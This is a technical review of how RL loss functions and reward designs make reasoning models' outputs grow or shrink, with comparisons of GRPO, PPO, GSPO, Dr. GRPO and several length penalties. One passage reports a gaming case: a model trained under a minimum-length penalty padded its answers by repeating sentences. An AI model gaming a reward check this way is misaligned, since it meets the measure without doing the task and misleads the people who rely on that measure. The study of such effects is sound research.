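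These averages pool answers to different problems, so difficulty confounds them. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got only 142 of its 2,000 MATH500 answers wrong, and most of those were probably on the hardest problems.

Difficulty alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose there are 1,800 answers to easy problems, all 2,800 tokens long, of which 22 are wrong, and 200 answers to hard problems, all 11,800 tokens long, of which 120 are wrong. Right and wrong answers to the same kind of problem are equally long, yet the pooled right answers average about 3,190 tokens and the wrong ones about 10,410, nearly the same as the real figures. This example requires hard problems to take more than four times as many tokens as easy ones, whereas Hassid and colleagues measured a ratio of at most 2.9 between the hardest and easiest thirds of their maths questions. The hard problems in the example are the hardest tenth,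 which would stand out more than the hardest third, but difficulty may still not account for the whole gap.

Answers that got stuck could account for some of the rest. Fatemi and colleagues describe "deadends," states from which a model is unlikely to reach the right answer and in which it often repeats itself endlessly. A few dozen such answers would noticeably raise the average length in a group of 142.

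Hassid et al. and Feng et al. still found that shorter answers to the same problem were right more often. But the difference in length between right and wrong answers to the same problem is probably much smaller than a factor of three, since R1-32B's wrong answers to hard questions were only about a tenth longer than its right ones.

Even when wrong answers to a single problem are longer than right ones, the gap doesn't show that the extra reasoning is wasted. For example, the invented model that always checks makes a second attempt only after the first has failed, so its right answers average 375 tokens and its wrong ones 500. Preventing the second attempt would remove the longest and least accurate answers, but it would also reduce accuracy from 64% to 40%.

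In the same example, a reward for correctness could lengthen reasoning even when the covariance between length and reward is negative. Suppose that at some point in training 80% of the rollouts include a check. The mean length is then 376 tokens, with right answers averaging 351 and wrong ones 412. Under the idealised tilt, the mean would fall toward 351, largely because successful first attempts would become more common. But the network may be unable to learn to solve the problem at the first attempt, because it lacks the mathematical skill. Checking is a habit, and probably easier to learn. If the network can learn only to check, its mean length will rise toward 420.

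The covariance rule assumes that training can make each good answer more likely independently of the others, which is least realistic on problems that are hard for the model. So the finding that short answers are more often right doesn't refute the usual explanation for why R1-Zero's answers grew longer, though it doesn't support it either. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the growth comes mainly from the loss function, not from a need for longer reasoning.

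### When outputs got shorter instead

Several training runs without a general penalty on length have produced shorter outputs. In their paper on length-unbiased training, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that takes images as well as text. Output length collapsed when they used only ViRL39k, a collection of questions about charts, diagrams and other images, but grew when they added DAPO-MATH-17K, a set of maths problems that need more complex reasoning. The reward included a deduction for very long outputs, but it applied only above 3,584 tokens, so it did not favour shortening answers already below that length.

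Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the harder reasoning in the maths problems. That is plausible, but both runs used GSPO, a variant of GRPO, and GSPO's loss function favors shorter outputs. In a separate comparison, GRPO lengthened the same model's outputs. GSPO's bias toward short outputs comes from correct answers, so it may have been offset in the maths run simply because the model got more of the maths problems wrong.

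The shorter outputs did not obviously hurt accuracy. Across six tests of reasoning about images, the GSPO model averaged 43.6% whether its outputs had collapsed or grown, compared with 39.2% before training. A model trained with a different loss function, which kept outputs long, averaged 45.6%, so longer reasoning may have helped, though the new loss function could have improved scores in other ways.

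An audio model rewarded mainly for correct answers stopped reasoning almost entirely. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on multiple-choice questions about sound recordings. The reward weighted the correct answer at 0.9 and the required format, which had separate parts for reasoning and answer, at 0.1. Output length declined steadily toward zero over 400 training steps, after a brief plateau. Accuracy still rose on all three test sets, from 65.2% to 75.2% on MMAU, from 56.7% to 62.2% on MMAR and from 60.6% to 63.1% on MMSU.

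Yu and colleagues also trained a version whose reward included points for well-grounded reasoning and a small length penalty. Its output stayed stable in length, and it scored 78.0%, 65.8% and 65.9%. In one recording, an uncle does an impression and misunderstands his nephew's correction as praise. The model trained on correctness and format gave a one-line explanation and chose the wrong answer, while the other model followed the conversation and got it right. The improvement of about three points suggests that the first model had dropped some useful reasoning, though it seems merely briefer when compared only with the model it started from. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote and applied the criteria for good reasoning, and its judgments may have taught the second model more than to keep reasoning.

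The most extreme fall in length occurred in a model that judged research ideas. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, gave Qwen3-8B pairs of ideas and asked which would score higher on a particular benchmark. The reward was plus or minus 3 points for the choice, and plus or minus half a point for each of two formatting markers, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. Near the end of about 24,000 training steps, length rose sharply and reward dropped sharply. Length then fell to 9 tokens, enough for the markers and the choice but no reasoning, and stayed there while the reward recovered to its previous level.

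The jump in length may have helped cause the crash. Outputs were limited to 3,600 tokens, and one that hit the limit before giving an answer could score at most −3. A short output with both markers and a 70% chance of being right would average 2.2. If many long outputs hit the limit before answering, the covariance between length and reward would have become strongly negative, and training would have quickly shifted probability toward very short outputs. Mule and colleagues did not test this explanation.

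Shortening the output to 9 tokens reduced accuracy little, if at all. The model that stopped reasoning scored 72.7%, compared with 71.4% for one that had first learned from a small set of reasoning traces and kept producing coherent reasoning. Both did worse than a model trained by supervised fine-tuning to predict only the label, which scored 77.1%. Reasoning was apparently unnecessary for choosing the better idea. But the researchers also wanted an explanation of each choice, and the reward checked only that the markers were present. The 9-token outputs are therefore complete answers only if the task doesn't include explaining the choice.

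Mule and colleagues then penalized outputs shorter than 600 characters and slightly changed the KL penalty. The model padded its outputs by repeating three or four sentences before giving its choice, because the length penalty did not take into account what the added text contained.

### What goes with growth and shrinkage

Outputs seem most likely to grow when the starting model rarely checks its work and the problems are hard enough for checking to help. The model also has to be able to solve the problems some of the time. Zeng and colleagues found that training failed when the problems were too hard for the base model.

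The effect on length probably depends a good deal on the starting model. In SimpleRL-Zoo, outputs grew the most for base models that did little checking, apart from the smallest Qwen models, which mainly learned to break problems into steps. For models that already reason at length, Fatemi and colleagues report that a second phase of training on problems the models can at least occasionally solve shortens the reasoning, while accuracy stays the same or improves. Base models often keep writing after they answer, so some of the shortening early in training may come from learning to stop rather than from shorter solutions.

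The work on research ideas comes closer to a controlled test of the starting point's effect. With the same task and a similar training method, the model that began with reasoning traces kept reasoning, while the one that began without them stopped. But when Mule and colleagues trained the first model with a different loss function, its reasoning shrank over training and often became superficial. For example, it called an idea "more recent" when it had no information about dates.

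Reasoning tends to get shorter on tasks where a model can earn most of the reward without reasoning in words. This fits the audio questions and the research ideas, where the model only had to choose among given options. When reasoning barely affects correctness, the reward does little to counter other influences on length, such as the loss function, the risk of reaching the token limit, or chance. Points for format don't prevent the shortening, because an almost empty reasoning section can earn them.

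These patterns are only suggestive, partly because length varies so much between similar runs. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained MiniCPM5-2B-Base five times with GRPO, using the same reward and settings and changing only which 2,048 maths problems they drew from a common pool. The five models' average answer length ranged from 652 to 2,264 tokens. A difference between two single runs, such as the one between the two sets of image-model data, could therefore be partly due to chance.

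The two runs with the shortest answers also had the lowest accuracy, at 24.7% and 26.8%, compared with 29.8% to 34.7% for the other three. The researchers also tested a method that kept the same reward but gave more of the credit for successful answers to tokens where the model was uncertain between two options. With this method, answers averaged 2,812 to 4,066 tokens, and accuracy rose by 6.6 points on average. The gains were about 12 points on problems that the GRPO models solved up to three-quarters of the time, but only 2.6 points on problems they had never solved and 1.1 on those they nearly always solved. We would expect this pattern if longer reasoning helped mainly on problems of medium difficulty. But the method changed more than length, and Liu and colleagues say their experiments can't separate the effect of length from that of the other changes.

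## How much of the change in length comes from the loss function rather than the reward?

In at least one experiment, the loss function caused all of the change in length. The reward scores whole answers, and the loss function turns those scores into a weight for every token. Runs with the same model, dataset and reward can produce answers of very different lengths if their loss functions weight long and short answers differently.

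### What dividing by length does

For one prompt and a group of G sampled answers, GRPO maximizes

J = (1/G) · Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) · Σₜ min(ρᵢₜ · Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ),

usually with a KL penalty. Lᵢ is the number of tokens in answer i and Aᵢ is its advantage. The ratio ρᵢₜ compares the probability of token t under the current policy with its probability under the policy that sampled the answer. Clipping means that a token stops contributing once its probability has moved by more than ε in the intended direction. At the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1 and clipping plays no part. Leaving out the constant 1/G, each token of answer i then has a weight of Aᵢ/Lᵢ in the gradient.

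Take a group of four answers to one question:

| Answer | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 |
| Right, 400 tokens | +1 | +0.0025 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −1 | −0.0025 |

Length and correctness are unrelated here, so the pushes on length cancel. The right answer adds 0.01 to the push toward stopping at token 100, and the wrong answer subtracts 0.01. For stopping at token 400, and for continuing past token 100, the amounts added and subtracted are both 0.0025. The pushes also cancel if only one answer in eight is right, because the right answer then has an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong answer about −0.38, which sum to zero across the eight answers.

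The mean length stays the same, but the lengths of right and wrong answers can diverge. Per token, the update encourages the short right answer four times as strongly as the long one, and discourages the short wrong answer four times as strongly as the long one. If the network can distinguish right answers from wrong ones as it writes, its right answers should get shorter and its wrong answers longer.

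If both right answers are 100 tokens long and both wrong ones are 400, each token of a right answer gets +0.01 and each token of a wrong one gets −0.0025. Without dividing by length, the weights would be +1 and −1, so the update would discourage each token of a wrong answer as strongly as it encourages each token of a right one. Even with the division, this update favors short answers, so weak punishment of long wrong answers isn't enough by itself to increase the mean length.

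The covariance rule gives a more exact test if we put A/L in place of the reward:

Cov(L, A/L) = E[A] − E[L] · E[A/L].

In a GRPO group E[A] is zero, so mean length rises when the average weight per token, E[A/L], is negative and falls when it is positive. The formula also applies when the advantages don't average to zero. If every answer has an advantage of −1, and lengths of 100 and 400 tokens are equally likely, the covariance is −1 + 250 × 0.00625, or about +0.56. If every advantage is +1, the covariance is about −0.56. Without dividing by length, the covariance would be zero in both cases. So dividing by length makes answers grow when negative advantages dominate the update and shrink when positive ones do, even if every answer gets the same reward.

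### Dr. GRPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues described this length bias in March 2025. They derived the gradient of the expected reward and found that it contains no division by length. Their corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant, such as the token budget. It also drops the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never solves.

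The base model Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on competition maths problems, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO, with a reward only for correct answers. Under both algorithms, answers got longer as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, answers kept growing under GRPO, but Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five maths benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were substantially shorter than the GRPO model's, with no loss of accuracy. A Llama model with extra maths pretraining showed a similar contrast.

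Some growth remained after the correction, and this is the part that the reward is most likely to have caused. The comparison can't show exactly how much of the change came from the loss function, because Dr. GRPO changes two things at once. Dropping the standard deviation reduces the weight of questions that the model nearly always fails, which could also have affected the length of its wrong answers.

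Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division by answer length in all five open-source implementations of PPO they checked, although the PPO formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence fills a context of the same size and the division only rescales the loss. Replications of R1-Zero that used these libraries therefore can't independently test whether the growth in length came from GRPO's loss. The "aha moment" isn't clear evidence of a newly learned skill either, because the base model behind R1-Zero already wrote things like "wait" and "aha" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate.

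If the bias works as described, the growth should come from training on wrong answers. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They compared GRPO with two simpler methods. One trained the model to imitate its own right answers, and the other also made its wrong answers less likely. Under GRPO and the method that used both kinds of answer, wrong answers got shorter and then much longer. When the model learned only from right answers, its right and wrong answers stayed about equally long.

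This links the growth to wrong answers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, because leaving out wrong answers also removes everything else the model learns from them. The model that learned only from right answers solved 53.6% of the test puzzles, compared with 65.9% for the one that learned from both and 71.4% for GRPO.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, provide less direct evidence. They used GRPO to train two R1-Distill models on either only correct answers or only wrong ones, then tested them at output limits of 32,768 and 8,192 tokens. A model that writes more should lose more accuracy under the lower limit.

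| Points lost on AIME 2024 under the tighter limit | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 9.6 | 16.0 |
| Trained on wrong answers only | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Trained on right answers only | 3.8 | 1.3 |

The models trained on wrong answers lost more than those trained on right ones, as expected from the bias, but much less than the original models. Training on wrong answers alone therefore seems to have made the models rely less on long outputs, probably because Mu and colleagues also cut answers off at 8,192 tokens during training. An answer that hits the limit before reaching a conclusion counts as wrong, so this training would have discouraged many of the longest answers.

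### Growth when every answer fails

Fatemi and colleagues came closest to removing the reward's influence. They used PPO to train R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four olympiad problems that it had failed to solve even with extensive sampling. Every answer earned −0.5, so the reward didn't favor any answer over another, but the outputs still got longer.

Their explanation starts from how PPO assigns credit. Let R be the actual reward minus the value network's last prediction. The last token's advantage is R, and each earlier token gets a share that shrinks by a factor λ per step, here 0.95, plus some error from the network's other predictions. In a long answer these shares add up to about R/(1 − λ), or 20R, regardless of length. The loss is minus the average advantage over the answer's T tokens:

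loss ≈ −R / (T(1 − λ)) + an error term.

With R = −0.5, a 1,000-token answer has a loss of 0.01 and a 10,000-token answer has a loss of 0.001. With a positive R, the shorter answer has the lower loss. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favors longer answers when the model fails and shorter ones when it succeeds.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the loss values alone. An optimizer follows the gradient, which depends on how the loss would change if the token probabilities changed but the sampled answers stayed the same. The update doesn't compare the loss of a short answer with that of a long one and move toward the lower. Fatemi and colleagues also plot loss and length and find that loss fell as length rose, but if R is constant, the formula makes the loss fall whenever answers get longer, whatever the cause.

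The same prediction follows from the gradient. The end-of-sequence token comes last, so it receives the full negative advantage. A token 20 places earlier receives about a third as much, and one 200 places earlier receives almost nothing. So each failure mainly makes the model less likely to stop where it stopped. Dividing by T adds to the effect, because a short failed answer then counts for more per token than a long one. But the growth would occur without the division, so Dr. GRPO's correction alone wouldn't remove it from PPO.

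This requires the value network to be wrong. If the network had learned to predict −0.5, R would have been zero and the policy would have had nothing to learn. Fatemi and colleagues' theorem assumes that the network's estimate stays between zero and the true value, so that R has the same sign as the reward. They argue that a penalty for moving away from earlier predictions keeps the estimate in that range.

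Fatemi and colleagues prove that under GRPO, making the end-of-sequence token less likely lowers the loss when an answer has a negative advantage, and making it more likely lowers the loss when the advantage is positive. But the same is true of every other token in the answer. Making a token in the middle less likely moves probability to the alternatives, which include stopping. Suppose the chance of stopping is the same at every token and the loss isn't divided by the answer's length. Discouraging an answer of average length then leaves the chance of stopping unchanged, while discouraging a shorter one lowers it and discouraging a longer one raises it. A negative advantage is therefore not enough to make outputs longer, contrary to what Fatemi and colleagues say.

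When they ran GRPO on four unsolvable problems, the outputs collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens. All the answers in each group got the same reward, so only the KL penalty was left. They suggest that short answers incur a smaller penalty. That explanation is incomplete, because a policy that starts out identical to the reference model incurs no penalty at any length. Something else, perhaps noise in the updates, must have changed the policy first. Constant failure made outputs much shorter under GRPO but longer under the other algorithm.

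Large datasets also contain many problems for which the sampled answers are all right or all wrong. When Mu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each problem in two common training sets, only 46.9% of the problems in one set and 27.1% in the other produced both right and wrong answers. Those problems still provide a signal in ordinary training, so a collapse like the one on four unsolvable problems is less likely.

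Fatemi and colleagues think that Liu, Chen and colleagues misread the GRPO loss, because a longer answer increases both the number of terms in the sum and the number the sum is divided by. This is a fair point about the value of the loss. Immediately after sampling, every token in an answer has the same advantage A, so the answer contributes −A to the loss whatever its length. But the bias that Liu, Chen and colleagues describe is in the gradient, where each token's weight is A/L for an answer of length L. Fatemi and colleagues use the same factor in another of their theorems to show that the shorter of two correct answers usually gets the stronger update at its first token. The two groups disagree about the reason, but both expect GRPO to favor short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones.

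The PPO account also predicts that answers should get shorter once the model succeeds often enough. Fatemi and colleagues gave two R1-Distill models a second round of PPO on eight maths problems. Averaged over four benchmarks, output fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 5,249 to 3,149 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy dropped by 1 to 3 points on the three maths tests and rose by 12.5 and 7.4 points on the science questions. The fall in length fits the theorem, but it also fits the simpler explanation that shorter answers were more often right, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the loss function from that of the reward.

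### GRPO against GSPO

In February 2026, Liu, Yin and colleagues compared two training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct that used the same data, reward and settings but different loss functions. Answers got longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

GSPO uses one probability ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios. When that ratio leaves the permitted range in the intended direction, all of the answer's tokens drop out of the update together. The range was slightly wider on the upper side, so right answers dropped out once their ratio rose by 0.25% and wrong answers once it fell by 0.2%. This follows a common practice called clip-higher, which gives unlikely tokens more room to become likely.

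Liu, Yin and colleagues argue that the lopsided clipping range removes more wrong answers than right ones, so positive advantages outweigh negative ones. GSPO still divides by length, so this surplus of positive advantages shortens answers. If both wrong answers in the group of four are removed, the 100-token answer gets +0.01 per token and the 400-token one gets +0.0025. GRPO clips individual tokens, and far fewer of them, so its positive and negative advantages stay closer to balance.

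This explanation correctly predicts the direction of the length change under GSPO, but it doesn't explain why answers grew under GRPO. A GSPO run with equal limits on both sides would test it directly. Some of the difference between two single runs could also be chance, as the MiniCPM runs suggest.

The correction, Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization (LUSPO), multiplies each answer's term in the objective by its length, which cancels the division.

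| Model | Mean tokens, GSPO | Mean tokens, LUSPO | AIME 2024, GSPO | AIME 2024, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7% | 83.6% |

On AIME 2025, the larger model's score rose from 59.2% to 76.3%. So at least some of the reasoning that GSPO suppressed was probably useful, although LUSPO may also have improved training in other ways.

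LUSPO and Dr. GRPO both remove the division by length, but answers got longer with LUSPO and shorter with Dr. GRPO. Removing the division can lengthen or shorten answers, depending on which advantages dominate and how long the right and wrong answers are.

### Putting the division back

The largest of these experiments used division by answer length to stop answers from growing longer. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning, without human-written solutions. The reward was one point for a correct answer and one for the right format. In the first stage they used a token-level loss, which adds up the loss on every token without dividing by the length of the answer. They chose it because base models tend to write short answers and they wanted longer reasoning. They also doubled the output limit every 800 steps, from 4,000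 tokens up to 64,000.

Answers grew steadily, even on simple questions that the model already answered correctly. In a test with a 104-billion-parameter model, a limit of 32,000 tokens produced answers nearly twice as long as a limit of 16,000, with only a marginally higher reward. Tang and colleagues call this "length inertia." They suggest that the model learns to get a higher cumulative reward by generating more tokens, but a correct answer gets the same reward at any length. They also point out that a long right answer has a larger total gradient under the token-level loss. The same is true of a long wrong answer, so this can't explain the growth unless right and wrong answers differ in some other way.

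Before the second stage, Tang and colleagues went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on the shortest correct answers from the first stage, with redundant passages removed. They then resumed reinforcement learning with a sample-level loss, which divides by length as GRPO does, and dropped the KL penalty. Because they changed several things at once, better evidence of the loss's effect comes from a separate test on the 104-billion-parameter model, which compared the two losses directly. Answers grew markedly longer under the token-level loss but stayed about the same length under the sample-level loss.

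Some of the unwanted growth in these experiments came from a loosely written format rule rather than the loss. Under that rule, the 104-billion-parameter model appended endless garbled text after its answer, and length rose sharply while the reward stayed flat. Tang and colleagues fixed this by rewarding only outputs that closed the answer properly and then stopped.

Tang and colleagues therefore restored the division by length for the same reason that Liu, Chen and colleagues removed it. Apart from its treatment of the standard deviation, Dr. GRPO's loss is essentially the one that made Ring-Zero's answers grow. Practical advice also conflicts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends switching to a loss that divides by length if answers grow while accuracy stays flat. It presents this as a cure for the same bias that Dr. GRPO removes by not dividing. *A First-Principles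 Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) agrees with Dr. GRPO about the bias but notes that Dr. GRPO's gradients are noisier.

*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how each loss can distort training. Under token-level averaging, the total push toward right answers and the total push away from wrong ones are each proportional to that group's mean length. If wrong answers are longer on average, the push away from them is stronger than the push toward right answers, and the reverse is true if right answers are longer. Dividing each answer's loss by its length restores the balance but gives each token in a long answer less weight.

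Both groups of researchers could be right if the lengths of right and wrong answers were distributed differently in their runs. Here are two invented groups of four, with the direction that the covariance rule predicts for mean length:

| Right answers | Wrong answers | Token-level loss | Sample-level loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 and 250 tokens | 100 and 500 tokens | Falls | Rises |
| 100 and 500 tokens | 250 and 250 tokens | Rises | Falls |

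In the first group, wrong answers are longer on average, so a loss that weights all tokens equally shortens answers. Dividing each answer's loss by its length gives the 100-token wrong answer −0.01 per token and the 500-token one −0.002. The update then mostly discourages stopping early, and mean length rises. This could describe the Dr. GRPO experiment if some wrong answers broke off early and others ran on too long. In the second group, both effects are reversed, so equal weighting lengthens answers and dividing by length shortens them. This could describe Ring-Zero if right answers were either quick solutions or long ones in which the model checked and corrected itself.

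The mix of questions may also matter. If the loss isn't divided by answer length, a question with 10,000-token answers contributes ten times as many equally weighted tokens as one with 1,000-token answers. The hardest questions usually get the longest answers, and extra checking is most likely to help on them. A network that learns to reason at length on those questions could start doing the same on easy ones, which would explain length inertia better than cumulative reward does. The sample-level loss would weaken this effect by giving the hard questions less influence.

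No one has directly tested either explanation. To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to record the lengths of right and wrong answers to the same questions, from the start of both kinds of run.

The choice of loss may matter less for accuracy than for length. Huang and colleagues compared token-level and sample-level losses on two models and two maths datasets. The token-level loss reached a higher peak accuracy in three of the four settings, and the sample-level loss had the higher accuracy at the end of training in three of the four. The gaps were at most 1.3 points at the peak and 2.7 at the end. But Huang and colleagues limited answers to 2,048 tokens for one model and 8,192 for the other, which left much less room for growth than Ring-Zero had.

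When the token limit is high, the extra length can lower accuracy. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with token-level averaging and a limit of 16,000 tokens. On AIME 2024, the model's answers grew to over 12,000 tokens, and it solved 19.5% of the problems. When they added a length penalty to the same training, the best version solved 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens.

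## How do length penalties shorten reasoning, and at what cost in accuracy?

On maths tests, length penalties have shortened reasoning by a quarter to three-quarters, often with no loss of average accuracy. When accuracy does fall, it usually falls on the hardest problems, and the losses are worst when a strong model is trained under a tight length limit.

A penalty acts directly on the covariance between length and reward. If every answer loses γ points per token, the covariance becomes

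Cov(L, R − γL) = Cov(L, R) − γ · Var(L).

In the first invented example, with answers of 100, 200 and 400 tokens and higher rewards for longer ones, the covariance between length and reward was 43.5 and the variance of length was 12,900. A penalty above about 0.0034 points per token, or a third of a point per 100 tokens, would therefore make answers initially shrink instead of grow. In RLHF, where longer answers were the main way to raise the reward, Singhal and colleagues found that length penalties often stopped training from working at all. When the reward is for correctness, the model can also raise it by getting more answers right.

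### Four designs

Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compares each answer with the others sampled for the same problem:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest).

A right answer gets λ, but a wrong answer gets λ only if λ is negative, so it earns no bonus for being short. The trainer multiplies this length term by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness.

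If a group has four right answers of 200, 400, 600 and 1,000 tokens, their terms are 0.5, 0.25, 0 and −0.5, because the 400-token answer is a quarter of the way along the 800-token range and the 600-token answer is halfway. Only relative position counts, so a group of two right answers of 500 and 510 tokens would also get 0.5 and −0.5. Adding a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens to the first group would raise the term for the 1,000-token answer from −0.5 to about 0.06.

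Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, scale down the reward for right answers and leave wrong ones at zero:

R = 1 − α · σ((length − mean) / standard deviation).

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from only the correct answers to that problem. The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Since α is below 1, even an extremely long correct answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

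Truncation, the bluntest design, gives a score of zero to any answer that runs past a fixed limit. Below the limit, length doesn't affect the score. ThinkPrune (2025) and DLER (discussed below) both work this way.

In the fourth design, length-controlled policy optimization (LCPO), the prompt states a target length, such as "Think for 600 tokens." The regularly updated survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes two versions. The exact version subtracts points in proportion to the distance from the target n, giving R = correctness − α · |length − n|. It penalizes stopping 400 tokens early as much as running 400 tokens over, so on an easy problem the model can earn a higher reward by padding. The maximum version penalizes only answers that exceed the target.

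Here are the total rewards for the same four correct answers. The settings are invented: a weight of 1 for the Kimi term, α = 0.2 for Arora and Zanette, a limit of 500 tokens, and an exact target of 600 tokens with 0.001 points deducted for each token above or below it.

| Right answer | Kimi k1.5 | Arora and Zanette | Truncation | LCPO, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 1.5 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.6 |
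| 400 tokens | 1.25 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 600 tokens | 1 | 0.89 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.6 |

### How much they save

Arora and Zanette trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill models for only 100 steps. With α = 0.1, the 7B model's answers on MATH500 fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and its accuracy fell by 1%. The reduction in length was larger on easier problems. Compared with the same training at α = 0, training at α = 0.2 used 77% fewer tokens on the grade-school problems of GSM8K but only 22% fewer on the competition problems of AIME 2024. At α = 0.4, answers shortened so quickly that accuracy dropped more.

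Later methods are more selective about what they penalize. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARLCP, which counts words such as "wait" and "hmm" and penalizes both these words and total length, again only in right answers. Across five maths tests, it shortened the 1.5B model's answers by 53.1% on average while accuracy rose by 5.8 points. For the 7B model, the figures were 35.0% and 2.7 points. ARLCP also shifts weight between its two penalties according to how many of these words an answer contains. This seems to matter little, since with fixed weights the 1.5B model's answers were still 47.5% shorter and accuracy rose by 5.5 points. Penalizing reflection matters more, since with a penalty on length alone the answers were 58.1% shorter but accuracy rose by only 1.4 points.

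*Shorten After You're Right* (Yuan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) delays the length penalty until accuracy is improving steadily, and then applies it only to right answers that are much longer than the shortest right one. Length fell by 40% on logic problems, with a 14-point gain in performance, and by 33% on maths, with performance unchanged. These are averages over training steps, so they measure savings during training, not the length of the finished model's answers.

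Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, leave length out of the reward. When all 32 sampled answers to a problem are right, they cut any answer that is more than three standard deviations longer than the average down to that limit and score it again. If 31 answers take 1,000 tokens and one takes 5,000, the limit is about 3,210 tokens. If the long answer has not reached its conclusion by then, it now counts as wrong, and training pushes the model away from it. Without the cut, the model would have learned nothing from this group, because all 32 answers were right.

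The table shows results for R1-Distill models on AIME 2024. It includes DLER (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a recipe built around a 4,000-token limit.

| Method and model | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette, 7B, α = 0.2 | about 14,000 | about 9,000 | – | 2% lower |
| ARLCP, 1.5B | 12,256 | 5,951 | 30.0% | 34.2% |
| ARLCP, 7B | 10,547 | 6,795 | 51.5% | 56.7% |
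| DLER, 7B | 13,241 | 3,230 | 55.4% | 55.6% |
| Outlier truncation, 1.5B, 4,000-token limit | 15,498 | 3,342 | 30.0% | 43.1% |
| Outlier truncation, 1.5B, 8,000-token limit | 15,498 | 5,151 | 30.0% | 52.2% |

Arora and Zanette report a 30% reduction, but a fall from 14,000 to 9,000 is 36%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so consistently solving one more raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

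### Why accuracy can survive, or even rise

A model that simply runs out of tokens loses much of its accuracy. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) capped the ordinary Qwen3-4B at 2,048 tokens, and average accuracy on four maths tests fell from 62.4% to 31.9%, with 93.3% of the answers hitting the cap. The trained models do much better at short lengths because they have learned to reach a conclusion in the space available.

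But most of the rise in accuracy probably comes from reinforcement learning, not from brevity. To isolate the penalty's effect, Wu and colleagues also ran the same training without outlier truncation. Under an 8,000-token limit, the 1.5B model scored 51.5% on AIME 2024 with 6,879 tokens without truncation, and 52.2% with 5,151 tokens with it. Truncation therefore cut token use by a further quarter without lowering accuracy, but it accounted for almost none of the 22-point gain and only about a sixth of the total saving in tokens. Most of the saving came from the rest of the training, including the 8,000-token limit, and the same is probably true of the 78% cut under the 4,000-token limit.

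The token limit on the test can also exaggerate the accuracy gain from shortening a model's reasoning. With a context of 16,000 tokens, Yu, Gao and colleagues measured 51.5% on AIME 2024 and 35.0% on AIME 2025 for the original 7B model, and 56.7% and 39.6% for the ARLCP model. Wu and colleagues gave the original model 32,768 tokens and measured 55.1% and 39.9%. Prompts and grading may differ between the two papers, but much of ARLCP's gain at 7B could come from answers that no longer get cut off.

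Penalties also seem to remove more text from wrong answers than from right ones. Liu, Dong and colleagues counted the steps in the 7B model's reasoning on AIME 2024. Right answers fell from 245 steps to 108, and wrong ones from 736 to 131. Shortening an attempt that would have failed does not lower accuracy, and some of the original failures were near-endless loops that never reached an answer.

Nohara and colleagues offer an explanation for why shorter reasoning is sometimes better. They trained families of models that differed only in the type or strength of length control. In many of these families, accuracy peaked at an intermediate length, in both code and maths. Beyond that length, the most common answer to each problem kept getting more accurate, but a smaller share of samples agreed with it.

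An invented case with two problems shows how both can happen. A model that reasons briefly gets the first problem right 90% of the time and the second 30%, usually giving the same wrong answer to the second. Its average accuracy is 60%, but its most common answer is right on only one of the two problems. A model that reasons at length gets the first problem right 60% of the time and the second 50%. Its average accuracy is 55%, but its most common answer is right on both. The first model is therefore better when taking a single answer, and the second is better when taking a majority vote over many answers.

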